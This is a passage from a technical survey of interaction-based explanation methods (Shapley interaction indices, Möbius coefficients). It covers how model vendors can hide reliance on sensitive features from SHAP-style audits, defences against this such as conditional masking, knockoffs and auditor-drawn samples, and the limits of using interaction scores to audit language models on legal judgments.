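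Suppose every loan application has a gender column and a title column (Mr or Ms), and the two always match. Model A uses the gender column to raise the predicted risk of women with short employment, and model B uses the title column to do the same. The models agree on every real applicant, but marginal masking creates artificial applicants whose gender and title don't match. Gender and its interaction with employment therefore get nonzero scores in model A and zero in model B. Conditional masking never separates gender from title, so it gives both models the same scores.

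Frye and colleagues found this difference in two neural networks that predict income from census data. The networks gave the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. In the second network, sex had an average marginal Shapley value of zero, but the conditional Shapley values were similar for both networks.

Lin and colleagues proved a limit on how far such explanations can diverge. Suppose two models have outputs between −B and B and differ by at most ε on realistic inputs. If a share q of the inputs that masking creates for a coalition are realistic, the two models' values of v for that coalition differ by at most

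q × ε + 2B × (1 − q)

With ε = 0.01, B = 1 and q = 0.9, the limit is 0.209, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% of inputs that are unrealistic. With perfect conditional masking, q is 1 and the limit is 0.01. The paper covers only single-feature scores. For a pair's SII, the limit is four times as large, as it was for changes to the input. It is therefore 0.04 under perfect conditional masking and 0.84 if q is 0.9 for every coalition.

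In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that relied only on race or gender but behaved differently on masked inputs. As a result, SHAP no longer ranked the sensitive feature first in 67% to 100% of test cases, depending on the dataset and setup. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) left the model unchanged and reduced a sensitive feature's score through their choice of background data. The median reduction was about 90% on two datasets and about 50% on two others.

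### What carries over to interactions

Both demonstrations used single-feature scores. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers and lists no attack or defence that involves an interaction index. No published experiment appears to test one directly, so what follows is derived from the definitions.

All five indices assign zero to any interaction that includes a player that never changes v. So if gender has no effect on the masked outputs, a pairwise report is no better than a single-feature report at revealing that the model relies on gender.

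The unmasked applicant is an exception because the full coalition is a real input. Suppose a model ignores gender on every masked input, but its output for the unmasked applicant is d higher than the masked outputs imply. The Möbius coefficients of all smaller sets are unaffected, and the coefficient of the full set is d. This coefficient belongs to all the features jointly, so every index divides it evenly among them. The table shows the shares for ten features and d = 0.6.

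| Index, up to pairs | Added to each pair | Added to each feature |
|---|---|---|
| SII | 0.067 | 0.060 |
| k-SII | 0.067 | −0.240 |
| STII | 0.013 | 0 |
| FSII | 0.033 | −0.087 |
| Banzhaf | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Gender gets only these amounts, so its scores are the same as those of a column the model never uses. The pair scores are also so small that, with a salience threshold of 0.1, this effect would not put any pair in the report, even though it changes the applicant's predicted risk by 60 percentage points.

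### The gap as a warning sign

An even spread is unusual enough to be a useful clue. In the example, masking gender, the application number, or both lowers the output by the same 0.6. With baseline masking, an auditor can check whether each column has the same effect when masked alone. This takes 11 model runs, one for the unmasked applicant and one for each masked column.

A uniform drop suggests that the model treats real and masked inputs differently, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible. To find that feature, the auditor can compare d across applicants. If d averages 0.3 for women and −0.3 for men, the model probably relies on gender or a close proxy. Averaging over all applicants would give about zero and hide this difference.

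Models that were not designed to hide a sensitive feature can still cause false alarms. If the baseline is a code for "missing" and the lender rejects all incomplete applications, masking any column changes the decision. Neural networks can also respond erratically to masked inputs.

The sign can also be absent when a model does conceal something:

- The value of d is zero for applicants whom the model would treat the same way with or without its reliance on gender.
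- An applicant with only gender masked may still look real. The model then reveals its reliance on gender in that one comparison, but the comparison has a weight of only 1/10 in gender's Shapley value. The auditor should therefore look at it separately.
- Under marginal masking, the fully masked input consists of complete background rows, which are real too. If their average output departs from the pattern by e, each pair's SII increases by (d + e)/9 instead of d/9. With d = 0.6 and e = −0.6, the pair scores show nothing.
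- Estimators that look for a few large effects would probably discard the gap. In the Fourier terms that SPEX and ProxySPEX use, it consists of 1,024 coefficients of about 0.0006 each.
- Manipulated background data leave the model unchanged, so they produce no such gap.

### Comparing masked inputs with their neighbours

In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) developed a more general test for inconsistent behaviour. It requires only a set of real records that the auditor has collected and black-box access to the model's final decisions.

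For each input, the method finds the nearest real records and sorts them by whether the model gave them the same decision. The input's score is

distance to the other decision / (distance to the same decision + distance to the other decision),

where each distance is a summary, such as the median, over the neighbours in that group. If neighbours with the same decision are at a distance of 1 and those with the other decision are at 3, the score is 0.75. If the distances are reversed, it is 0.25, which means that the model's decision is unusual for this kind of input.

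The auditor then compares the scores of real inputs with the scores of inputs the explainer creates. Many low scores among the created inputs suggest concealment. The table shows this difference for SHAP and LIME on data about defendants (COMPAS), borrowers (German Credit) and US communities (Communities and Crime). Where a cell has two values, they come from two versions of the concealment.

| Dataset | SHAP, no concealment | SHAP, concealment | LIME, no concealment | LIME, concealment |
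|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| German Credit | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates the two groups. For LIME, the threshold must be between 0.11 and 0.12, which an auditor would be unlikely to guess in advance. The method needs few records, since its accuracy hardly fell when it used only 10% of the COMPAS data.

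These results are encouraging, but they cover only eight models per explainer, all simple rules that behave predictably on masked inputs unless someone intervenes. A complex model may behave unpredictably even without intervention, so the false alarm rate in a real audit could be much higher.

The test uses inputs and decisions before anyone calculates a score, so it should apply equally to interaction explanations that use the same masking. Real concealment may also be less exact than in the derivation. In the SHAP experiments, the concealing models distinguished real inputs from masked ones with a balanced accuracy of only 71% to 85%. The gap would therefore affect many coalitions and would not be spread perfectly evenly across them.

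Carmichael and Scheirer also use the scores to repair explanations. Their program discards masked inputs with unusually low scores and generates new ones until it has enough. They measured how well the resulting rankings matched the features the model used. On German Credit, concealment lowered this measure for SHAP from 0.24 to 0.12, and the repair raised it to 0.27. On COMPAS, the repair raised it from 0.24 to between 0.26 and 0.28, compared with 0.29 without concealment.

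Nearly empty coalitions have a lot of weight in SII, but they usually produce the least realistic inputs. Discarding unrealistic inputs may therefore leave the repaired interaction score dependent on a few unrepresentative replacements in those coalitions.

### Keeping masked inputs realistic

Conditional masking prevents concealment because two models that agree on all real data get the same conditional scores, including for interactions.

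This guarantee is weaker when the models agree on most of the data but not all of it. In the bound that Lin and colleagues proved, ε is the largest difference between the models on any real input. Two networks that agree on 98.5% of people could still differ greatly on the rest, and the bound would then allow very different explanations. Correlations in the data also affect conditional scores, which makes them harder to interpret.

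*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fills in absent features as marginal masking does, but averages only over the resulting inputs that a classifier labels realistic. If two models differ by at most δ on those inputs, their values of v also differ by at most δ, and their SIIs for any pair of features differ by at most 4δ.

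ManifoldShap was tested on a model that returned x1, with a second feature, x2, that had a 0.85 correlation with x1. A correct explanation ranks x1 first for every input. Conditional Shapley values ranked x2 first for more than 30% of 500 inputs, and ManifoldShap did so for 4%. When the model's behaviour was changed outside the region containing 99.9% of the data, a method not restricted to that region ranked x2 first for more than half of the inputs, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

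In a second test, models used only race on realistic inputs and only unrelated columns elsewhere. On both the COMPAS and the Communities and Crime datasets, ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of the 500 cases and never ranked an unrelated column first. Marginal and conditional Shapley values both ranked an unrelated column first more often than race. Conditional Shapley values failed because the researchers had made those columns correlate with race.

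The test favours ManifoldShap because the models appear to have changed their behaviour at the same estimated boundary that the method used to decide which inputs to keep. An auditor would have to estimate the boundary without knowing where the audited party had drawn it. Keeping a wider region of inputs lets in more manipulated outputs, while keeping a narrower one makes the scores depend more on correlations.

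The restriction can also produce a nonzero interaction score when the model contains no interaction. Suppose a model adds two features that always match, and each is 1 for half of the population and 0 for the rest. For an applicant with two 1s, marginal masking gives v = 1 with neither feature present, 1.5 with one and 2 with both, so the pair's score is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0. If ManifoldShap keeps only matching pairs, v is already 2 with one feature present, and the score becomes 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1.

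Knockoff imputation avoids this problem. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a record, built so that replacing any real values with their copies leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. The masked inputs should therefore look like real data. Baniecki and Biecek describe the method as effective against the kind of concealment that Slack and colleagues demonstrated, but the test they list covers only rule-based models on one credit dataset.

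Each knockoff record acts as an ordinary baseline, so the pair in the earlier additive model f = x1 + x2 has an interaction score of 0, whereas conditional masking gave it −1.

The drawback is that knockoffs may be too similar to the original. In the earlier example, the model is f = x1 and the applicant has the value 1 on both features. If the features' correlation is 0.99 instead of 0.5, a standard knockoff of x1 averages about 0.99, so replacing x1 lowers the output by only about 0.01, compared with 1 under marginal masking. If a sensitive feature has a close proxy, the defence can therefore hide the model's reliance on it even when the audited party isn't trying to. The effect is milder at moderate correlations. For f = x1 × x2 and a correlation of 0.5, the pair's score falls from 1.5 to about 1.1. The protection also depends on how well the knockoffs reproduce the real data.

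Other defences in the survey draw replacement values from a neighbourhood around the applicant, or from generators trained to produce similar records. These defences have a related weakness, because every score that includes gender is zero if all the replacements have the applicant's gender.

### Explaining from real decisions alone

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu et al., 2026) avoids masked inputs by using real inputs and the model's existing outputs for them. The method learns to predict those outputs from random subsets of the features. Each feature value gets one number, and the sum of these numbers predicts the output. The most important feature is the one whose value changes the prediction most.

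In ten experiments on credit and criminal justice models built to hide their use of a sensitive feature, this method ranked that feature first in more than 89% of cases in every experiment, and in all cases in six of them. SHAP and LIME ranked it first in at most 5% of cases, with one exception. This method never queried the models, so they could not respond differently to the explainer.

These scores show what predicts the model's decisions, so a feature can get a high score merely because it correlates with one the model uses. The method is also additive, so it can miss a feature whose effect depends on another. If a model favours women in one occupation and men in another, and the two effects balance, gender alone predicts nothing and gets a score of zero. Adding pair terms to the fit might reveal the combination, but the paper did not test this.

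Auditors can also evaluate finished explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) recreated the setting of Slack and colleagues and found that a quality measure called AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. AXE helps only if the auditor has a better explanation to compare with the one the company submitted.

### Who chooses the background data

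None of these checks on the model's behaviour would reveal biased background data, because the model itself has not been tampered with. In the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe, the company first gives the auditor the model's outputs for its whole dataset, grouped by the sensitive feature. The outputs differ between groups, and the auditor uses SHAP to find out whether the sensitive feature explains the difference. For privacy reasons, the company provides only a small sample of complete records, which it selects itself.

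The auditor can test whether the sample looks random by comparing the model's outputs on it with those on the full dataset. Laberge and colleagues used two standard statistical tests, which wrongly flagged honest samples at most 5% of the time. The tests consistently failed to detect the fraud across 46 manipulated samples of 200 records per group. They compared only model outputs, whose distribution the company had kept close to the original. Comparing the distributions of age, occupation and other columns might reveal more, if the company discloses them for the full dataset.

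Interaction scores also depend on the mix of background rows, but a sample that hides a single-feature score may leave the pair scores intact. Consider f = x1 × x2 for an applicant with values (1, 1), where x1 is the sensitive feature.

| Background | Score of x1 | Interaction of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row (0, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Row (2, 1) | −1.00 | 0 |
| Both rows equally | −0.25 | 0.50 |
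| Two-thirds (0, 0), one-third (2, 1) | 0 | 0.67 |

In the last mix, the score of x1 is zero but its interaction with x2 is larger than in the balanced data. A company hiding gender in a pairwise report on a table with 20 columns would have to use a single sample that keeps gender's own score and its 19 pair scores near zero. That should be harder than hiding one score, though nobody appears to have measured how much harder. Laberge and colleagues report only preliminary results for hiding several sensitive features at once.

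The most direct defence is for the auditor to sample the background data. The company could first number its records and give the auditor the model's output for each one. The auditor could then pick record numbers at random, obtain those records from the company, run the model on them and check that the outputs match the list. This would expose many substitutions, but not an altered record that gives the same output as the original.

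Random selection limits manipulation even if the company can influence the draw a little. Suppose gender's true score is 0.30 and varies between background rows with a standard deviation of 0.5. A score estimated from a random sample of 200 rows then has a standard error of 0.035. Choosing the most favourable of 20 samples would lower the score by about 22% on average, to about 0.23. Laberge and colleagues also found that repeated random draws reduced the sensitive feature's score less than their method did.

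Having the auditor draw the data does not correct a dataset that was unrepresentative from the start, and it does not protect against a model that responds differently to masked inputs. The vendor may also have regrouped ages or merged categories before the auditor draws the data, and Hwang and colleagues showed that such changes can lower a sensitive feature's score.

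## Sensitive-feature effects above the reported order

A report limited to pairs of features may not show how much a decision depends on gender, even if the background data is honest and the model treats masked inputs normally. Suppose a lender's model uses three independent columns, each +1 for half of the applicants and −1 for the rest: gender (women +1), job type (office +1) and region (north +1). The output is the product of the three. Among office workers in the north, a woman gets +1 and a man gets −1. Among manual workers in the north, a woman gets −1 and a man gets +1. Switching gender reverses the sign of the output for every applicant.

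Under marginal masking, averaging over any absent column gives 0, so v is 0 for every coalition except the full one. The Möbius coefficients of orders 1 and 2 are therefore zero, and the coefficient of the triple equals the whole output. The table shows the reports for an applicant whose output is +1. The signs reverse if the output is −1.

| Report, up to pairs | Gender alone | Each pair with gender | Sum of all reported scores |
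|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SII | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| k-SII and FSII | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| STII | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

k-SII, FSII and STII spread the whole effect over the smaller sets. A truncated list of Möbius coefficients loses the effect entirely, but an auditor can notice this because the list adds up to 0 instead of 1.

Real data are rarely balanced this exactly. If 60% of applicants have +1 in each column, the Möbius coefficients for an applicant with three +1s are 0.03 for gender, 0.13 for each pair and 0.51 for the triple. Small background samples also create lower-order scores by chance. Bordt and von Luxburg found such spurious effects when they estimated functions made up of a single high-order effect. For a three-feature function, more samples removed the spurious effects. For a seven-feature function, Bordt and von Luxburg could reliably detect the high-order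 effect but not measure it precisely.

### Averages that cancel

Gender has a Shapley value of +1/3 for half of the women and −1/3 for the other half, so its signed average among women is zero. The same is true of men. Each pair's SII is +1/2 or −1/2 and also averages to zero within each group, so even separate averages for men and women do not reveal gender's effect.

Comparing approval rates can fail in the same way. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that approves only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it approves half of each gender and half of each racial group, but no black women. The paper proposes auditing many subgroups defined by combinations of protected attributes. This would expose that classifier but not the lender's model if gender is the only protected attribute, because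 the lender's model has the same distribution of outputs for men and women.

Effects can also cancel within one person's score. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature can score zero even though it takes part in several interactions with different signs. Suppose the output is the product of the three columns minus a third of the gender value. For a woman with three +1s, the Shapley value of gender is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, yet switching her gender would change the output from 2/3 to −2/3. The interaction would show up in her pair scores, since gender has an SII of 1/2 with each of the other two columns.

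Cancellation seems to be common in trained networks. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) measured it for AND and OR interactions with a coefficient between 0 and 1, where lower values mean more cancellation. The coefficient averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks.

### Dilution among many features

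If the model multiplies more columns of the same kind, changing gender still reverses every output, but gender's scores shrink. The table gives the absolute values of these scores.

| Columns multiplied | Shapley value of gender | SII of each pair | STII of each pair | Change when gender is switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2 |
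| 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2 |

With ten columns, the exact scores are 1/10 for each feature, 1/9 for each SII pair and 1/45 for each STII pair. The SII pairs barely pass a salience threshold of 0.1, and the STII pairs fall below it. Any five pairs without gender whose effects are larger than 1/9 would also keep every pair that includes gender out of a top-five list.

A threshold set relative to the largest score can be even stricter. If two other columns have a pair effect of 3, a threshold of 5% of the largest score is 0.15, which removes all the SII pairs from the ten-column product.

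Raising the reported order to 3 would fully reveal the three-column effect, but not the ten-column one. Thies and colleagues showed that the estimates also get noisier as the order rises.

### Switching gender on real records

The most direct test is to switch the gender column in a real record, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. The output rises or falls by 2 for every applicant, however many columns the model multiplies. The auditor needs to average the absolute changes, because the signed change from man to woman is +2 for half of the combinations of the other columns and −2 for the rest.

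Fumagalli and colleagues describe a closely related measure, the full effect of a feature, which is the output for the complete input minus the output with only that feature masked. It gives full weight to every Möbius coefficient that includes the feature. The triple therefore has weight 1 in gender's full effect, compared with 1/3 in gender's Shapley value and 0 in gender's effect when everything else is masked. Calculating the full effect requires only two values of v.

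The changes can also show which columns gender interacts with. In the three-column example, the output as a woman minus the output as a man is 2 × job × region. This difference depends on only two columns, so a pairwise explanation of it captures the whole effect. In general, explaining the difference instead of the output lowers the order of every interaction involving gender by one.

### Total-effect indices and mean absolute scores

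Variance-based indices summarise the effect over a population. Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, apply two of them to fairness:

- The first-order index is the share of the output's variance that gender explains on its own. It is 0 for the product.
- The total index is the average variance that remains after fixing all the other features, divided by the output's variance. It is 1 for the product, because gender alone then determines whether the output is +1 or −1.

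For a two-valued gender column that is independent of the others, the total index can be computed from the switching test. If p is the share of women, it equals

p × (1 − p) × (mean squared change) / (variance of the output).

In the balanced example, the total index is 0.25 × 4 / 1 = 1. When 60% of applicants have +1 in each column, the total index is still 0.96, while the first-order index is about 0.0015.

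Bénesse and colleagues link the first-order index to statistical parity, which requires outputs to have the same distribution for each group. They also state that a total index of zero for one sensitive feature makes a model fair for every combination of features that includes it. A total index of zero does rule out interactions with that feature, but the model can still be unfair to groups defined partly by it. For example, a model that used only race would have a total index of zero for gender and could still treat black women differently from white women.

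Auditors who already have an explanation for each applicant can also average the absolute scores. This avoids cancellation between people but not dilution. Gender's mean absolute Shapley value is 1/3 for the three-column product and 1/10 for the ten-column product. Sampling error also inflates these averages, so a small value may be noise.

### The error a pairwise report leaves

Another approach measures how much of the model's behaviour the reported scores fail to reproduce. Muschalik and colleagues do this by comparing sums of the scores with v over all coalitions. They found that scores that included pairs fit much better than single-feature scores, but the fit got worse as the interactions in the model became larger.

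The fit can look reassuring even when the reported explanation misrepresents the model. For the three-column product, k-SII and FSII match the model's output exactly on the complete and fully masked inputs and are off by 1/6 on each of the six partly masked inputs. If all eight inputs have equal weight, R² is 0.81, even though every pair coefficient is zero.

Testing the fit on random masks can be even less informative. The ten-column product affects only one of the 1,024 coalitions, the complete input, where efficiency forces the scores to add up correctly anyway. Masking one feature at a time, as in the earlier check for concealment, reveals more. When the output is +1, FSII predicts 0.65 for each input with one feature masked, but the true value is 0.

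Enouen and Liu suggest a test that needs no masking, training a model with only single-feature and pair terms on the same data. If this model matches the original model's accuracy or predictions, they consider the explanations generally trustworthy. For the three-column product, the best such model predicts 0 for everyone and explains none of the variance.

For an audit, matching the model's predictions is a better criterion than accuracy, since an equally accurate model might not use gender at all. Even a report that closely matches the predictions can miss an effect that accounts for 1% of the variance but decides the outcome for a few applicants. A poor match shows that the report is missing something, which may or may not involve gender.

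A pair's score can also be split by the number of other features present, as Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) do in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*. For gender and job in the ten-column product, the score is 0 when zero to seven of the other columns are present and 1 when all eight are. SII is the average of these nine scores, 1/9. Calculating the score with all eight present takes only four values of v: for the complete input, with gender masked, with job masked, and with both masked.

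### Correlated substitutes for gender

The switching test fails if the model uses a substitute for the sensitive feature. Suppose the model multiplies title, job and region, where title always matches gender, as in the earlier example. Switching only gender doesn't change the output, but switching gender and title together changes it by 2 again.

Bénesse and colleagues use four indices to separate joint effects from correlation. The second version of each index excludes any influence that gender shares with other columns.

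| Data | First-order | Total | First-order, correlation excluded | Total, correlation excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute for gender | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Title always matches gender | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the same whether the model multiplies gender or title, because the two never differ in the data. Of the four indices, only the total index that includes correlation detects the effect in both rows.

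Bénesse and colleagues applied related indices that compare whole output distributions to census data on 48,842 people. For a boosted-tree model of income, the index for sex was larger when it included sex's correlation with other features. They conclude that removing the sex column is not enough to make the model fair.

Masking gender conditionally, with all the other features present, also fails to show its effect when other features carry similar information. In a simulation with four features, Fumagalli and colleagues found that full effects under conditional masking became small at a correlation of 0.9, because the remaining features supplied most of the missing information.

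Some audits use only past decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) introduces CONDOR, a test of whether a ranking still depends on protected attributes after accounting for the features relevant to the task. CONDOR would probably detect the original three-column product, since gender determines the output once job and region are known. If title counts as a relevant feature, however, gender adds no further information, so CONDOR would find nothing. Comparing overall rankings for men and women would also find nothing, because gender alone doesn't predict the output.

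With substitutes, the auditor has to switch several columns at once. This is easy for titles but harder for occupation or shopping history, where there is no single correct value for the same person with a different gender.

### Ordinary training and deliberate design

A product with no lower-order effects is hard for a neural network to learn. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) analyses two-layer networks that see a new example at each training step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a pure product of three inputs out of d takes roughly d² steps to learn, whereas x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 takes roughly d. With 100 inputs, that is 10,000 steps compared with 100. In the experiments of *The staircase property* (2021), networks learned the simple terms of such sums first and then built up to the complex ones. A pairwise report would usually show some sign of an effect learned this way, although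 the scores might understate its size.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found a similar pattern in trained models. They examined 20 film reviews with DistilBERT and 20 image-caption pairs with CLIP. For each of the largest interactions, they removed one feature at a time and checked whether the remaining set's effect was also among the largest. On average, this was true more than 80% of the time.

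This finding is weaker evidence about hidden effects than it appears, because it is based on Fourier coefficients. A pure three-feature AND effect of size 1 has eight Fourier coefficients, one for each subset of the features, each with absolute value 1/8. The effect therefore scores 100% on this measure, even though its Möbius coefficients of orders 1 and 2 are zero. The finding is a good reason to use tree proxies, which learn such patterns well, but it doesn't show that the effect would appear in a pairwise report.

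Zhang and colleagues provide evidence against very wide effects, finding that for most inputs the average output rose smoothly as more features were present. The ten-column product instead stays at 0 until the last feature is present, then jumps to 1 or −1. A three-column product in a ten-column table can still fit the smooth pattern, because its average rises gradually to 0.47 with eight features present, 0.70 with nine and 1 with ten.

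High-order interactions also generalised less well. In a second model trained on the test data, more than 70% of the effect of single features reappeared, compared with about 33% for groups of six. High-order effects may therefore often come from overfitting, but an applicant is still affected if the model's decision depends on one.

There is some evidence that low-order explanations can miss a feature's importance in real models. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues found that median income had almost no effect on its own but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. This is surprising because income alone predicts prices well in that dataset, so the result needs replication.

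None of this limits someone who builds a model to evade a pairwise report. Deng and colleagues designed training losses that strengthen or weaken pair interactions at chosen context sizes, so a developer could favour interactions that appear only when nearly all the features are present. A vendor could also write the product term directly into the code, so the model would not have to learn it.

In some cases, changing the data format would be enough to move an effect above the reported order. Suppose a model multiplies gender by a customer segment coded +1 or −1, with equal numbers of each. The vendor could replace the segment column with two columns, one filled at random with +1 or −1 and the other equal to the segment times that random value. Recovering the segment then requires both columns, whose product equals it. The model's outputs stay the same, but the pair effect becomes a three-column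 effect with no lower-order Möbius coefficients. Masking the two new columns together as one player would restore the original pair score.

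## Interaction explanations as evidence about language models

A pairwise report can miss an effect that decides the outcome. Research on language models often runs the opposite risk, because it treats the interactions that an analyst extracts as the reasoning behind an answer. Lou and colleagues call them "primitive inference patterns", and other researchers have used them to judge legal models and to study training. The phrase can mean three different things:

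- The scores predict the model's output on masked versions of the same prompt.
- They predict its behaviour on new, natural text.
- They describe the computation inside the model.

### Universal matching

The mathematical support for the first claim is the universal matching property. For every coalition T,

v(T) = v(none) + the AND scores of all sets inside T + the OR scores of all sets that share a player with T

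AND scores can match the outputs of any function exactly. Suppose the output is 0.3 with two words masked, −1.2 with only the first present, 2.5 with only the second and 0.7 with both. Using AND scores alone, the first word must get −1.5 and the second 2.2. These predict 0.3 − 1.5 + 2.2 = 1.0 when both words are present, so the pair must get −0.3 to bring the total to 0.7. The same method works for any number of words, because each larger set has its own score, which can make up the difference between the output and the total from smaller sets. For ten words, there are 1,024 outputs and 1,024 adjustable numbers, including v(none), the output with every word masked. The OR scores add another 1,023 adjustable numbers.

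A perfect match on all masked inputs is therefore no evidence about the model. Experimental checks can have the same problem. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare the sum of the interactions with the outputs of several language models and find errors close to zero. But their extraction method has the 1% noise allowance described earlier, and they measure errors on the same scale. If the sum includes every interaction, the error can't exceed 1% whatever the function, so the check is informative only if the sum leaves out the small interactions.

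### Sparsity

Proponents base their case mainly on sparsity. Chen and colleagues, who developed the extraction method and tested it on BERT, argue that a few salient interactions can match all 2^n outputs. Lou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both report that a prompt typically has 50 to 150 interactions. Random outputs would generally need far more interactions to match. If 100 interaction scores reproduce 1,024 outputs (n = 10), those outputs have a simple structure, and the interactions describe it compactly.

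Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that interactions are sparse under three conditions:

1. The model has no interactions above some order M.
2. The average output never falls as more players are present.
3. The average output doesn't drop too sharply under masking. If u(k) is the average increase over the fully masked output with k players present, then u(j) ≥ (j/k)^p × u(k) for any smaller number j and some constant p.

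With p = 2, for example, half of the words must preserve at least a quarter of the full effect on average. The number of salient interactions then grows at most roughly as n^p. *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a usual range of 1.5 to 2 for p. For ten words, this means about 32 to 100 interactions, ignoring constants, which is close to the reported counts.

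The conditions are plausible for many prompts, but a model that responds only when all ten words are present violates the third. That model still has just one interaction, so the conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary. Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task rather than the architecture, because many tasks require a model to handle partly hidden inputs.

Part of the sparsity comes from the method. Analysts choose the AND-OR split that minimises the total absolute score, and the legal study also trained its baseline to make the interactions as sparse as possible. Including OR scores doubles the number of candidates. For ten words, 100 salient interactions are about 5% of the 2,046 candidates, but about 10% of the 1,023 AND scores, which alone can match any function.

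Many small scores can also add up. In one legal case, the 50 strongest interactions had an average absolute score of 0.078, and the other 2,000 or so averaged 0.005. The top 50 add up to 3.9 and the rest to about 10, so the supposedly negligible scores make up about 70% of the total absolute score. The small scores may largely cancel each other, but to check this, an analyst would have to compare the sum of the top 50 alone with the model's output on all 1,024 masked inputs.

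### An audit of legal judgments

The legal study is the most detailed attempt to use interactions to audit language models. It covers two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and two trained for law, SaulLM-7B (English) and BAI-Law-13B (Chinese). The researchers drew 100 random cases for each of five tasks, from datasets of English and Chinese cases. Two senior legal experts chose ten informative phrases in each case as players. A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers, including three with more than eight years' experience as criminal trial judges, then labelled the phrases by majority vote:

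- Relevant phrases are direct reasons for the judgment.
- Irrelevant phrases give other details, such as the time of day or a person's mood.
- Forbidden phrases are misleading, such as those describing another defendant's actions.

An AND interaction counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones, while an OR interaction counts in proportion to its share of relevant phrases. The reliable share is the sum of the reliable absolute effects divided by the sum of the absolute effects of all salient interactions.

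Chen and colleagues conclude that over half of the interactions represent unreasonable or incorrect justifications, even when the model's judgment is correct. Because the measure weights interactions by strength, "over half" describes the size of the effects more than the number of interactions. In individual examples, the reliable share ranged from 30% to 87%. These examples are not a random sample. The researchers shortened the cases, used only those the model judged correctly, and added emotional words or occupations to see whether the model would use them.

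In one example, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM correctly identifies Andy's offence as assault. The phrases about Bob's actions are forbidden, but "with a shovel" scores 0.93 and "death" scores −1.04. The reliable share is 41.5%.

The study gives no chance level for this share, although the labels strongly affect it. The table shows what percentage of all possible AND interactions would count as reliable in this case and in a robbery case with no forbidden phrases.

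| Phrases in the interaction | Assault: 4 relevant, 2 irrelevant, 4 forbidden | Robbery: 3 relevant, 7 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 31% | 53% |
| 3 | 17% | 71% |
| 4 | 7% | 83% |

For OR interactions of any size, the average is 40% in the assault case and 30% in the robbery case. SaulLM's 41.5% is therefore about what randomly chosen single phrases or OR interactions would give, and higher than larger random AND groups would give. Its reliable share in the robbery case was 81.4%, but some of the difference arises because that case has no forbidden phrases.

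The labels apply to the complete case, but the scores depend on masked versions of it. The AND score of "death" is based largely on a text in which that phrase is visible and the other nine are masked. If Andy's actions were hidden, a careful lawyer might also think a simple assault less likely after learning that Andy's co-defendant had caused a death. The negative score therefore doesn't show that SaulLM confuses the two men when given the whole case. A more direct test would be to rewrite Bob's actions in the complete text and check whether Andy's charge changes.

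### Changing the index, the masking or the wording

Chen and colleagues don't report repeating the audit with another index, baseline or wording. The choice of index alone can change the reliable share. Suppose the output rises by 0.10 when "bit" (relevant), "death" (forbidden) or both are present.

| Description of the same outputs | "bit" | "death" | Both | Reliable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
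| One OR interaction | – | – | 0.10 | 50% |
| Möbius coefficients | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 33% |
| SII | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 25% |

A different baseline or wording would change v, so exact figures such as 41.5% would probably change too. The weaker finding that Bob's actions affect the output on some masked inputs would still hold under a different index, because it concerns the outputs rather than how an index divides them.

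The models relied mainly on small groups of phrases, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence against long-chain reasoning. This conclusion is also doubtful, because the prompt asked for a one-word charge and so gave the models no opportunity to reason in writing. Lou and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, which explains a single token and may miss multi-step reasoning.

The legal study also treats interactions that cancel each other as signs of noise. Cancellation exceeded 60% in 14 of the 15 model-dataset combinations, but the same measure gives 55% for the three-word game, which contains no noise.

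### Predictions about natural text

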